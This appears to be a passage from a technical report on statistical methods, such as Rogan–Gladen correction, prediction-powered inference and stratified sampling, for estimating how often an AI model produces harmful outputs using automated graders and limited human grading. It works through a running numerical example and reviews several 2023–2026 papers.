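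This correction works only if the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs are the same where they are measured and where they are applied. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless replies to requests for fiction and 0.05% of other harmless replies. If fiction is 20% of traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. If fiction grows to 30%, the rate rises to 0.125%. A developer who still subtracts 0.1% will overestimate the rate of harmful outputs by about 28 per 100,000, which is more than the true rate. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate, and then combining the results. This requires human grades for every group.

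*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) presents reusing a grader's calibration as a choice between two assumptions about what stays the same. The first, which Rogan–Gladen relies on, is that the distribution of grader scores stays the same among harmful outputs and among harmless ones. The second is that an output with a given score keeps the same chance of being harmful. If a new model produces less harm of the same kind, the first assumption can hold while the second fails. If users start asking about different things, the second may hold while the first fails.

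Changing the grader is easier than changing the model. As Fiedler points out, the developer can run the new grader on the outputs that people have already graded, so people don't have to grade them again. Changing the definition of harm does require new human grades.

### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Sharing a calibration set is most tempting when a developer wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. If both models have the same error rates, the false-positive rate cancels out of the comparison:

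difference in harm rate = difference in flagged share / J.

Suppose a new model halves the harm rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000 and the grader checks a million responses from each model. The flagged shares are 118 and 109 per 100,000, and dividing the difference by 0.899 gives the correct answer of 10, with a standard error of about 5. Estimating each model's false-positive rate from its own set of 1,000 harmless outputs would raise the standard error to about 157. Using a shared false-positive rate therefore requires far fewer human grades, but it is valid only if the two models' rates are the same.

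If they differ, the estimate for the new model is biased. In this report's terms, Fiedler's formula is

bias = [ p × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (change in false-positive rate) ] / J,

where p is the new model's true rate and J belongs to the model that supplied the calibration set. If the new model's false-positive rate is 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the bias is about 11 per 100,000, and the real improvement disappears.

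Fiedler, who works at Indeed, studied this kind of error in simulations of two models whose accuracy differed by five percentage points. The grader's J was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. As the gap in J grew, the comparison based on shared calibration became steadily more biased. At the largest gap, it was further from the truth than the raw comparison, and its intervals covered the truth less often. A form of PPI calibrated separately on each model stayed fairly stable.

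Fiedler found the same thing with real outputs, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two larger language models read each answer's reasoning, with the final choice removed, and judged whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and took the shared error rates from Qwen's answers alone.

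In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. After the shared calibration, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind with Mistral Large as the grader (95% interval: 19.4 to 49.3 points behind) and 21.8 points behind with Gemma 4 31B as the grader. Both intervals lay entirely on the side of Qwen, the less accurate model. Mistral Large had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so its error rates on Qwen's answers were poor estimates of its error rates on Gemma's.

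Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately on each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval with Mistral Large ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI with separate calibration gave the right direction but overstated the gap, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

Before trusting a corrected comparison, Fiedler proposes checking whether J is large enough for each model and whether the difference in J between the models is close to zero, given its confidence interval. Both checks showed clear problems in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were nearly tied. Passing the second check is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The checks also need human grades from both models, which offsets some of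 the human grading saved by sharing a calibration.

This evidence concerns accuracy on exam questions, where right and wrong answers are both common, so it doesn't show how often comparisons of harm rates are wrong. The formula for the bias still applies, but the check on J works poorly for rare harm. If sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, J falls by 0.10 but the estimate moves by only about 2 per 100,000. A rise of 1 in 10,000 in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by 11 per 100,000 but barely changes J. A developer should therefore compare the two false-positive rates directly. For a difference of 1 in 10,000 to equal two standard errors, people would have to grade about 800,000 harmless outputs from each model.

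### Limiting the grader's error rates to plausible values

Rogan–Gladen treats the measured error rates as exact when it calculates the estimate. Shen and colleagues instead estimate the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate together, by finding the values under which all the observed grades are most likely. The quantity they maximise is

a ln(ps) + b ln(p(1 − s)) + c ln((1 − p)f) + d ln((1 − p)(1 − f)) + A ln(F) + B ln(1 − F).

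Among the human-graded outputs, a is the number of harmful outputs that the automated grader flagged, b is the number of harmful outputs it missed, c is the number of harmless outputs it flagged, and d is the number of harmless outputs it did not flag. Among the outputs with only automated grades, A is the number flagged and B is the number not flagged. F is the expected share of flagged outputs given p, s and f.

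The method, constrained maximum likelihood, allows s and f to vary only within set ranges, so that a few unlucky labels can't push the estimated error rates to extreme values. A developer could set these ranges from outside knowledge of the grader. Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human-graded outputs as 75% credible intervals, which hold 75% of the probability after starting with every value equally likely. Ranges that exclude the true error rates add a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues also show that errors in sensitivity and in the false-positive rate affect the estimate in the ratio p to 1 − p. When p is 20 per 100,000, an error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate about 5,000 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

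One of their tests used Llama-3.3-70B to grade replies from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, in SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying unsafe replies. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best competing methods, and more than 30% lower when they grouped outputs by the grader's confidence and used separate error rates for each group. The gains were largest with few human labels. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified comments, and the corresponding reductions were up to 9% and 23%. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human grades, a 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more grades, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. These savings are useful but much smaller than the developer in the example needs.

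The ranges become unreliable when a random sample contains no harmful outputs, which is the case for most samples of 2,000 in the example. The human grades then provide no information about sensitivity, so its 75% range defaults to 0.125 to 0.875, which excludes the true value of 0.90. If the sample also contains one or two false flags, as it often will, the most likely harm rate under the formula is zero. The developer would do better to take the range for sensitivity from a separate set of harmful outputs, if the grader flags them at the same rate as harmful outputs in traffic.

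### Allowing for a changed mix of outputs

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in the fiction example, where a change in the mix of outputs changes the overall error rates. In this method, a grader gives each output a probability of being harmful, and the estimated harm rate is the average of these probabilities over all outputs.

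Ordinary calibration makes the probabilities right on average, so 15% of all outputs with a score of 0.15 should be harmful. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains that multicalibration also requires this within many overlapping groups. Suppose half of the outputs with a score of 0.15 are fiction, and 5% of the fiction and 25% of the rest are harmful. The score is right overall but wrong for both groups. If fiction grows to 80% of these outputs, only 9% of them will be harmful, but the old score would still give an estimate of 15%. A multicalibrated grader would give fiction 0.05 and the rest 0.25, so its average would fall to 9% without any new human grades.

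The method assumes that the chance of harm stays the same for outputs with the same features, even if some kinds of output become more common. Linder and colleagues prove that multicalibration then gives an unbiased estimate. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states and when a language model classified political texts from four countries. They caution that the calibration data should cover the main features that may differ between populations. A later paper, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), uses multicalibration to reduce graders' biases when they choose the better of two answers, and reports improvements on five benchmarks.

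None of these applications involves rare harm, and the assumption can fail for a new model. If the new model answers the same kinds of request more safely, its outputs may be less likely to be harmful than the old model's outputs with the same score and in the same group. The old probabilities would then understate the improvement. Rogan–Gladen could still work if the grader's error rates stayed the same.

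Calibrating very low scores also takes many human grades. The grader in the running example leaves 998,820 responses unflagged, and 20 of them are harmful, a rate of 2 per 100,000. If the score for these responses is too high by 5 per 100,000, the estimated harm rate is too high by almost the same amount. Measuring the rate among unflagged responses to within a standard error of 1 per 100,000 takes about 200,000 human grades, before the developer divides the responses into groups.

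## Using automated grades to sharpen a human-graded sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs only the automated grader's average error on a random sample of outputs, whereas Rogan–Gladen needs separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced PPI in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that for yes-or-no grades, PPI is equivalent to a method Chaganty and colleagues published in 2018.

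### Subtracting the grader's average error

PPI averages the proxy labels over all N outputs and subtracts the average error measured on the n outputs that people have graded:

estimate = average proxy label (all outputs) − average of (proxy label − human grade) (human-graded outputs).

In the running example, the average proxy label is 118 per 100,000. Suppose people grade 2,000 random responses and find that the automated grader wrongly flagged two of them and missed no harmful ones. The average error is then 2/2,000, or 100 per 100,000, and subtracting it gives an estimate of 18 per 100,000. One false flag would have given an estimate of 68, and three would have given −32.

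The estimate is unbiased even if the automated grader is terrible. If F is the share of responses it flags and p is the harm rate, its mean error in a random human-graded sample is F − p on average, so subtracting that error from F gives p on average. A grader that flagged responses by tossing a coin would flag about 50,000 per 100,000. The corrected estimate would still average 20 per 100,000, but its standard error would be about 1,100 per 100,000.

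The human-graded outputs must come from the same population as the automatically graded ones. Suppose the developer instead reuses the earlier calibration set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. The grader misses 10% of the harmful half, so its average error across the whole set is about −5 percentage points, and PPI gives a harm rate of about 5,070 per 100,000.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the grader must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If the developer rewrites the grader's prompt until the grader makes no errors on the 2,000 human-graded responses, the measured error is zero, so PPI returns the new grader's raw count.

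The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = F(1 − F)/N + (variance of the grader's error)/n.

The error is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The grader and the human disagree on about 102 in every 100,000 responses, so the error has a variance of about 0.00102, while the human grade has a variance of only 0.0002. With 2,000 human grades, the standard error is 71 per 100,000 for PPI and 32 per 100,000 for human grades alone, so adding the automated grades makes the estimate less precise.

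Labelling more responses automatically would not help, because the first part of the variance contributes a standard error of only 3.4. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar plateau when measuring the quality of search results. With 30 human-labelled queries, 3,000 automatically labelled ones gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000.

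### Giving the automated grades less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the proxy labels by a weight, λ. For a harm rate, their estimator is

estimate = average human grade + λ × (average proxy label over all outputs − average proxy label over the human-graded outputs).

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the automated grader. The difference in brackets shows whether the human-graded sample happens to contain unusually many flagged responses. If it contains three, its flagged share is 150 per 100,000 instead of 118. Such a sample probably also contains more harmful responses than usual, so the formula lowers the human estimate. This difference in brackets averages zero over many samples, so the estimate stays unbiased for any weight that the developer fixes before seeing the human grades.

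The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = covariance(human grade, proxy label) / [ (1 + n/N) × variance(proxy label) ].

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, apart from the factor containing n/N, the best weight is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. When harm is rare, the second share is tiny, so the best weight is almost exactly the grader's precision, which is 0.15 in the example. Plain PPI counts each extra flag as a whole harmful response, although only 15% of flags are correct.

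With this weight, the standard error falls from 32 to 29 per 100,000, the same improvement as adding about 320 human grades. Any weight between 0 and about 0.30 would be better than ignoring the grader, so the developer doesn't need to know the precision exactly. Nearly 90% of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the flagged responses, because a random sample of 2,000 contains only two or three of them. Stratified PPI samples and corrects groups of outputs separately, so the developer can use more of the human grades on flagged responses.

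Divekar's search example shows a larger gain where the outcome is common. Using PPI++ with 30 human-labelled queries and labels from Claude 3 Sonnet, he reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, equivalent to using about 48 human-labelled queries.

### Why precision matters so much

The gain from PPI++ depends on the correlation ρ between human and automated grades. When automated grades far outnumber human ones, using the best weight on the automated grades multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by 1 − ρ². The result is as precise as an estimate from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human grades alone.

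For yes-or-no labels, the covariance is the chance that both are 1 minus the product of their averages. With s for sensitivity, this is ps − pF. The variances are p(1 − p) and F(1 − F), so

ρ² = p(s − F)² / [ (1 − p) × F(1 − F) ].

If harm and flags are both rare, s − F is close to s, and 1 − p and 1 − F are close to 1. This leaves

ρ² ≈ ps²/F = s × (ps/F) = sensitivity × precision.

*The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves an equivalent result for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no labels. The coefficient approaches the square root of precision times recall as the number of correctly unflagged items grows without limit.

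In the running example, 0.90 × 0.15 is about 0.14. The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.90 and changes only the false-positive rate. All standard errors are per 100,000 and assume 2,000 human grades, which alone give a standard error of 32.

| False-positive rate | Precision | ρ² | Standard error, plain PPI | Standard error, PPI++ | Best weight | Equivalent human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
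| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 0.14 | 71 | 29 | 0.15 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64% | 0.58 | 25 | 21 | 0.64 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.85 | 12 | 12 | 0.95 | 13,400 |

Plain PPI improves on human grades alone only if the automated grader's precision is above roughly 50%. Otherwise, false flags add more variance than correct flags remove. With the best grader in the table, the standard error is as small as nearly seven times as many human grades would give on their own, but at 12 it is still more than half the true rate of 20.

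High precision is not enough if the grader misses most harm. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a precision of 80% has a ρ² of 0.16, barely above that of the example's grader. Even with perfect precision, ρ² cannot meaningfully exceed the sensitivity, so a grader that misses half of all harm can at most double the value of the human grades.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives from the same relationship a planning rule that automated grades reduce the required number of human grades by a fraction of about ρ². With the example's grader, estimating the rate of harm to within 20% would take about 430,000 uniform human grades instead of 500,000, provided that there were many more automated grades than human ones. With the best grader in the table, it would take about 74,000.

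### How PPI compares with Rogan–Gladen

Chen and colleagues compare these methods when the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs. They prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance. Maximum likelihood matches that variance in large samples. The constrained version from the previous section can therefore improve on PPI++ only by adding information about the error rates or by doing better in small samples.

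With 2,000 uniformly sampled human grades in the running example, the formulas give standard errors of 79 per 100,000 for Rogan–Gladen, 71 for plain PPI and 29 for PPI++. The human grades alone give a smaller standard error than either Rogan–Gladen or plain PPI.

Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which people graded 1% to 10%. The automated graders had sensitivities and specificities of 0.6 to 0.8. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. The lowest harm rate simulated was 10%, 500 times the rate in the running example.

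Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on users' votes in Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes for calibration, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 100.

These results favour PPI++ over the other corrections, but they don't show that the automated graders were useful. With 40 to 50 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard formula gives an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide from the human votes alone. Theory also predicts little gain from the two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, because they agreed poorly with users (Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46).

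### How far a grader can reduce the need for human grades

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using only the human grades and proxy labels of randomly chosen outputs can do better than PPI++ with the best weight. Automated grades can therefore multiply the value of human grades by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many the developer buys.

Their main theorem limits this further when each output is scored 1 if good and 0 if bad. If the automated grader agrees with the human verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model produces good outputs, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding automated grades then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human grades.

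This applies to harm if each harmless response counts as good. The model in the running example then scores 99.98%. The grader agrees with people on 99.898% of responses, which is below the model's score, so the condition holds and the gain is at most a factor of two. The actual gain is only a factor of 1.16. If the grader's false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, agreement rises to 99.997%, which is above the model's score, so the condition fails and the gain can reach a factor of nearly seven.

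The limit of two applies whenever the grader's disagreements with people are at least as common as harmful responses. The grader disagrees with people when it misses a harmful response or flags a harmless one. Missed harmful responses count toward both totals, so the condition holds exactly when false flags are at least as common as true ones, that is, when at most half of the flagged responses are harmful.

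Dorner and colleagues wanted to describe new models that are better than their graders at tasks where answering and judging are about equally hard. But recognising a harmful reply may be much easier than never producing one, so a quite capable grader can still meet the condition simply because harm is so rare. The flagged share alone is not enough to show whether a grader meets it, but a developer can check by having people grade a random sample of flagged responses.

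A high agreement rate does not replace this check. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still be useless, even if its raw count is right on average. For example, if 20 in every 100,000 responses are harmful, a grader that flagged 20 per 100,000 at random would give the correct harm rate and agree with people 99.96% of the time. Its flags would be uncorrelated with harm, so PPI++ would give them a weight of zero.

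In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, gains above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The theorem does not rule out larger gains if people grade a deliberately chosen sample, or if the developer accepts some bias, for instance by applying shrinkage after PPI.

### Estimating the weight from few human grades

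The best weight depends on a covariance that the developer has to estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate it from the human-graded sample and show that the resulting estimate of the harmful-output rate is at least as precise as human grades alone once the sample is large enough. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, show that it can be worse than human grades alone in small samples. They point out that the weight is the slope of a simple regression of human grades on proxy labels, and a slope fitted to a few points can be far off.

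In the running example, the sample of 2,000 usually contains no harmful responses, so the estimated weight is zero. If it contains one and the grader flagged it, the estimated weight is about 0.42. These are the two most common outcomes, and neither is close to the best weight of 0.15.

Using the same grades to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also biases the estimate. A harmful, flagged response raises both the weight and the sample's flagged share, so the formula tends to make its largest downward adjustments when the sample contains harmful responses. Over many samples, the estimate would average about 12 per 100,000 instead of 20.

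A more precise grader can make this worse. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a single harmful, flagged response usually gives a weight of about 2.6 and an estimate of −31 per 100,000. Eyre and Madras note that an existing PPI++ program keeps the weight between 0 and 1, which here would give an estimate of 19 per 100,000. The developer could also take the weight from separate data, such as the grader's precision in an earlier month. The estimate would then be unbiased even if the precision had since changed.

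Eyre and Madras propose two other remedies. Ridge-PPI adds a positive constant to the variance in the denominator of the weight, which pulls the weight toward zero. Sigmoid-PPI replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve that turns each proxy score into a value between 0 and 1. Both introduce some bias to make the estimate steadier. Eyre and Madras choose the strength of each adjustment by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to part of the human-graded sample and testing it on the rest.

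Eyre and Madras tested these methods on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had labelled by whether the model refused the request. For each sample size, they drew 350 random sets of human-labelled answers, each with 1,000 automatically labelled ones. On one model's answers, the average error was about 30% lower with PPI++ than with human labels alone. On another model's answers, PPI++ increased the error by up to 20%, while both new methods reduced it by about 10%. The automatic labels varied half as much for the second model, and Eyre and Madras suspect that this made the slope harder to estimate.

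The new methods helped most with about 20 human labels, and Ridge-PPI became almost identical to PPI++ as the number grew. But when harm is rare, 2,000 grades can provide less information than 20 grades of a common behaviour. If the sample contains no harmful responses, the estimated covariance is zero, so Ridge-PPI gives the automated grades zero weight, just as PPI++ does.

### When the sample contains no harmful responses

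The usual PPI intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when nearly all the values are zero and the average depends on one or two exceptions. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) reports that such intervals could become unstable in simulations when the sample was small and the condition was uncommon.

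In the running example, 67% of samples of 2,000 contain no harmful response. For those samples, PPI++ gives the automated grades a weight of zero and estimates a harm rate of zero with a standard error of zero. The 95% interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage can't be higher than 33%. A more precise grader would not change this, because a weight of zero removes its labels from the calculation. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale to improve coverage near 0% and 100%, but this doesn't work for these samples because the log-odds of zero is undefined.

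Plain PPI can fail whether or not the human-graded sample contains a harmful response. In about 13% of samples, the automated grader and the human agree on every response. The measured error is zero, so PPI reports the raw automated count of 118 per 100,000, with an interval of about 111 to 125. The true rate is 20, far outside that interval. The interval is narrow because the sample contains no evidence of how often the grader is wrong.

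Fixing the weight at 0.15 in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, but the interval can still be too narrow. If the sample contains one false flag and no harmful responses, the estimate is about 10 per 100,000 and its calculated standard error is 7.5. The true standard error is 29, mostly because other samples would contain a harmful response. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, worked well in the 2019 simulations, but it misses this variation when all 2,000 grades are harmless, because every resample is harmless too.

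The 95% guarantee for PPI++ applies in the limit as the number of human grades grows. When harm is rare, the number of harmful responses in the human-graded sample must also become large.

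## Choosing which outputs people grade

In the running example, the automated grader flagged 1,180 responses, including 180 of the 200 harmful ones, but a uniform sample of 2,000 contains only two or three flagged responses. The developer can instead have people grade a larger share of the suspicious responses than of the others. The estimate stays unbiased if every response has a known, nonzero chance of being selected and the calculation accounts for that chance.

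### Weighting each grade by its chance of selection

A response with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten responses, itself and nine that people did not read. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey sampling, therefore divides each grade by the response's selection probability, π:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over graded responses of (grade / π).

Importance sampling counts heavily sampled items for less and rarely sampled ones for more, as Leipus explains in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (2026). The scores that set the sampling probabilities can be poor without biasing the result. YouTube uses variants of this method to estimate how many videos break its rules, according to Liu. Developers can also reweight outputs from an altered model, but here the outputs already exist and developers only select which ones people grade.

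If people grade each response independently with its own probability, the variance is

variance = (1/N²) × sum over all harmful responses of (1/π − 1).

Harmless responses add nothing to the sum, whatever their weight, because their grade is zero. Under uniform sampling, every response has a π of 0.002, so each of the 200 harmful ones adds 499, and the standard error is again 32 per 100,000. A harmful response would add only 1 if its π were 0.5, but about 2,000 if its π were 0.0005. A few harmful responses that the developer considered safe can therefore account for nearly all of the variance.

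Without the weights, the share of graded responses that are harmful is a poor estimate of how often the model produces harmful responses. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which plans separate samples of flagged, unflagged and random sentences, warns that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of flagged and unflagged items estimates no well-defined quantity. If people grade 1,180 flagged responses and 820 others, about 9% of the graded responses are harmful, but that figure mostly reflects how the developer chose the sample.

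### Grading every flagged response

Suppose the developer does that. People grade the 1,180 flagged responses and confirm that 180 are harmful. The remaining 820 grades go to a random sample of the 998,820 unflagged responses, of which 20 are harmful. The sample has a 98.4% chance of missing all 20, in which case the estimate is 18 per 100,000. Otherwise it almost always contains one, which stands for 1,218 responses and raises the estimate to 140 per 100,000. Over many samples, the estimate averages 20 per 100,000, with a standard error of 16, half that of a uniform sample.

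The confirmed count is much more useful than a uniform sample, which usually finds no harmful responses. If the human grades are right, at least 18 in every 100,000 of the month's responses were harmful, and this lower bound has no sampling error. If a new model's million responses yielded only 90 confirmed cases, the drop would be obvious, but the automated grader might be flagging a smaller share of the new model's harmful responses.

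The guaranteed upper limit is worse than it would be with a uniform sample. By the rule of three, 820 clean grades are consistent with a harm rate of up to 3/820 among the unflagged responses, or about 365 per 100,000 of all responses. Adding the confirmed 18 per 100,000 raises the limit to 383, while 2,000 clean grades from a uniform sample would give 150. The limit is higher because the developer used more than half of the grades on about 0.1% of the responses, which left fewer for the rest.

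An assumption about the grader's sensitivity closes most of this gap. If the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs, 180 confirmed cases imply a total of 180/0.90 = 200. The grader's false-positive rate, which caused nearly all the error in the Rogan–Gladen estimate, no longer affects the result because people have checked every flagged output. If the developer measures sensitivity on 100 known harmful outputs and the grader catches 90, uncertainty about the sensitivity contributes a standard error of only about 0.7 per 100,000.

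This works only if the grader catches harm in traffic as often as it catches the known cases. If its sensitivity in traffic were 45%, the 180 confirmed cases would imply a true rate of 40 per 100,000, but the developer would still report 20. The 820 clean grades barely help check this because they are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 5%.

### Dividing the grades between groups

Grading every flagged response does not give the smallest standard error. Survey statisticians divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. If stratum h contains N_h of the N outputs, people grade n_h of them, and the grades within it have a standard deviation of S_h, the variance is

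variance = sum over strata of (N_h/N)² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h).

For a fixed total number of grades, Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the stratified estimate of the harm rate. It makes n_h, the number of outputs people grade in stratum h, proportional to N_h × S_h, where N_h is the number of outputs in the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of their grades. For yes-or-no grades, S_h is close to √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the harm rate in the stratum.

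In the example, a flagged response has a 15% chance of being harmful, so the standard deviation among flagged responses is about 80 times that among unflagged ones, but there are nearly 850 times as many unflagged responses. The best split is therefore about 173 grades for flagged responses and 1,827 for unflagged ones, which reduces the standard error to 11 per 100,000. About 96% of such samples still find no harm among the unflagged responses. Their estimates are typically within about 3 of 18 per 100,000, whereas grading every flagged response gives exactly 18. A developer who mainly wants a dependable count of detected harm might reasonably prefer to grade every flagged response.

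*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) argues that Neyman allocation is usually infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers, because estimating each stratum's variance itself takes many labels. In this example, a rough guess is enough. If the developer expects 5 or 80 harmful responses among the unflagged ones instead of 20, the standard error rises only from 10.9 to 11.1. A guess of zero is dangerous, however, because the formula would then assign no grades to the unflagged responses, and a small pilot would almost certainly find no harmful responses among them.

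Having the automated grader give a score instead of a yes-or-no label helps more than a better guess. Suppose 18 of the 20 missed harmful responses fall in a borderline group of 20,000. The best split of 2,000 human grades is then about 350 for flagged responses, 495 for borderline ones and 1,155 for the rest. The table compares the designs, each using 2,000 grades.

| Design | Flagged responses graded | Other responses graded | Standard error per 100,000 | Harm per 100,000 that clean grades in the lowest-scoring group cannot rule out |
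|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 2 or 3 | 1,998 | 32 | 150 |
| Every flagged response | 1,180 | 820 | 16 | 365 |
| Best split, yes-or-no label | 173 | 1,827 | 11 | 164 |
| Best split, graded score | 350 | 495 borderline, 1,155 others | 5 | 254 |

The last column covers only the lowest-scoring group, so a ceiling on the overall rate must also allow for harm in the other groups. The graded score halves the standard error but leaves a higher ceiling than a uniform sample does. Almost all the responses remain in the lowest-scoring group, and only grades from that group can show directly how much harm it contains.

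### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Stratified PPI combines this sampling with the correction from PPI++. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ within each stratum and averages the estimates, weighted by stratum size. Each stratum has its own weight, λ_h, for the proxy labels, so the developer can trust the automated grader more where it performs better. The number of human grades in each stratum should be proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of (human grade − λ_h × proxy label). That standard deviation is unknown before grading, so Fisch and colleagues approximate it from the automated grader's stated confidence.

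In large samples, stratified PPI provably has a variance no higher than that of PPI++ when each stratum gets human grades in proportion to its size. One test on a set of machine-written summaries used ten strata based on the automated score and allocated human ratings by confidence. With 300 human ratings, stratified PPI gave an interval about as narrow as 600 uniformly sampled human ratings gave without automated scores. As with PPI++, the coverage guarantee holds only in large samples.

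If the strata are "flagged" and "unflagged", every output in a stratum has the same proxy label. The correction is then zero, and stratified PPI reduces to a weighted average of human grades. Finer-grained proxy scores leave some variation within each stratum for the correction to use, but often not much. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. After they divided outputs into ten groups by score, even the best linear correction reduced mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%.

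They recommend starting with proportional sampling from score groups and a weighted average of the human grades. That suits their data, where both outcomes are common. But when harm is rare, proportional sampling again gives the flagged group only two or three of the 2,000 grades, so the standard error is about 29 per 100,000, the same as for PPI++ with the best weight.

Unequal allocation had larger effects than correction in their tests, both good and bad. When the automatic scores set the quotas, mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%. The largest increase, for one of the other six, was 71.7%. In that system's highest-scoring group, the automated grader gave every answer a probability close to 1 of being supported, so the group's quota fell from 25 grades to 5, but people judged only 77% of the group's answers supported. Making the grader's probabilities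 more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. An automated grader that gives unflagged responses a near-zero probability of harm could likewise lead a developer to have people grade too few of them.

A developer can also set the final quotas after a pilot, but the pilot's results then affect how much weight its own grades get. When Liu and colleagues set quotas this way and averaged all the grades in each group together, 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

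### Letting the grader's uncertainty set the probabilities

Active selection gives each output its own probability. In the method that Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) × [ sum of all proxy labels + sum over graded outputs of (human grade − proxy label)/π ].

If π is the same for every output, this is plain PPI. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the automated grader's root mean squared error on outputs of that kind. People then grade more of the outputs that the automated grader is likely to get wrong. In experiments on survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès needed up to about 80% fewer labels than with ordinary sampling.

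One measure of uncertainty for yes-or-no labels is twice the smaller of q and 1 − q, where q is the grader's probability that the answer is yes. Using it to choose which outputs people grade works poorly when harm is rare. Suppose the example's grader gives well-calibrated probabilities of 0.15 for flagged responses and 0.00002 for unflagged ones. The measure makes a flagged response about 7,600 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one, when the best ratio is about 80. The developer would grade every flagged response but only about 200 of the others. Part of the grading budget would go unused, and the standard error would be 32, no better than with a uniform sample.

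Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling so that no response's probability of being graded gets too close to zero. With an equal mix, people would grade about 900 flagged and 1,100 unflagged responses, and the standard error would fall to about 13.

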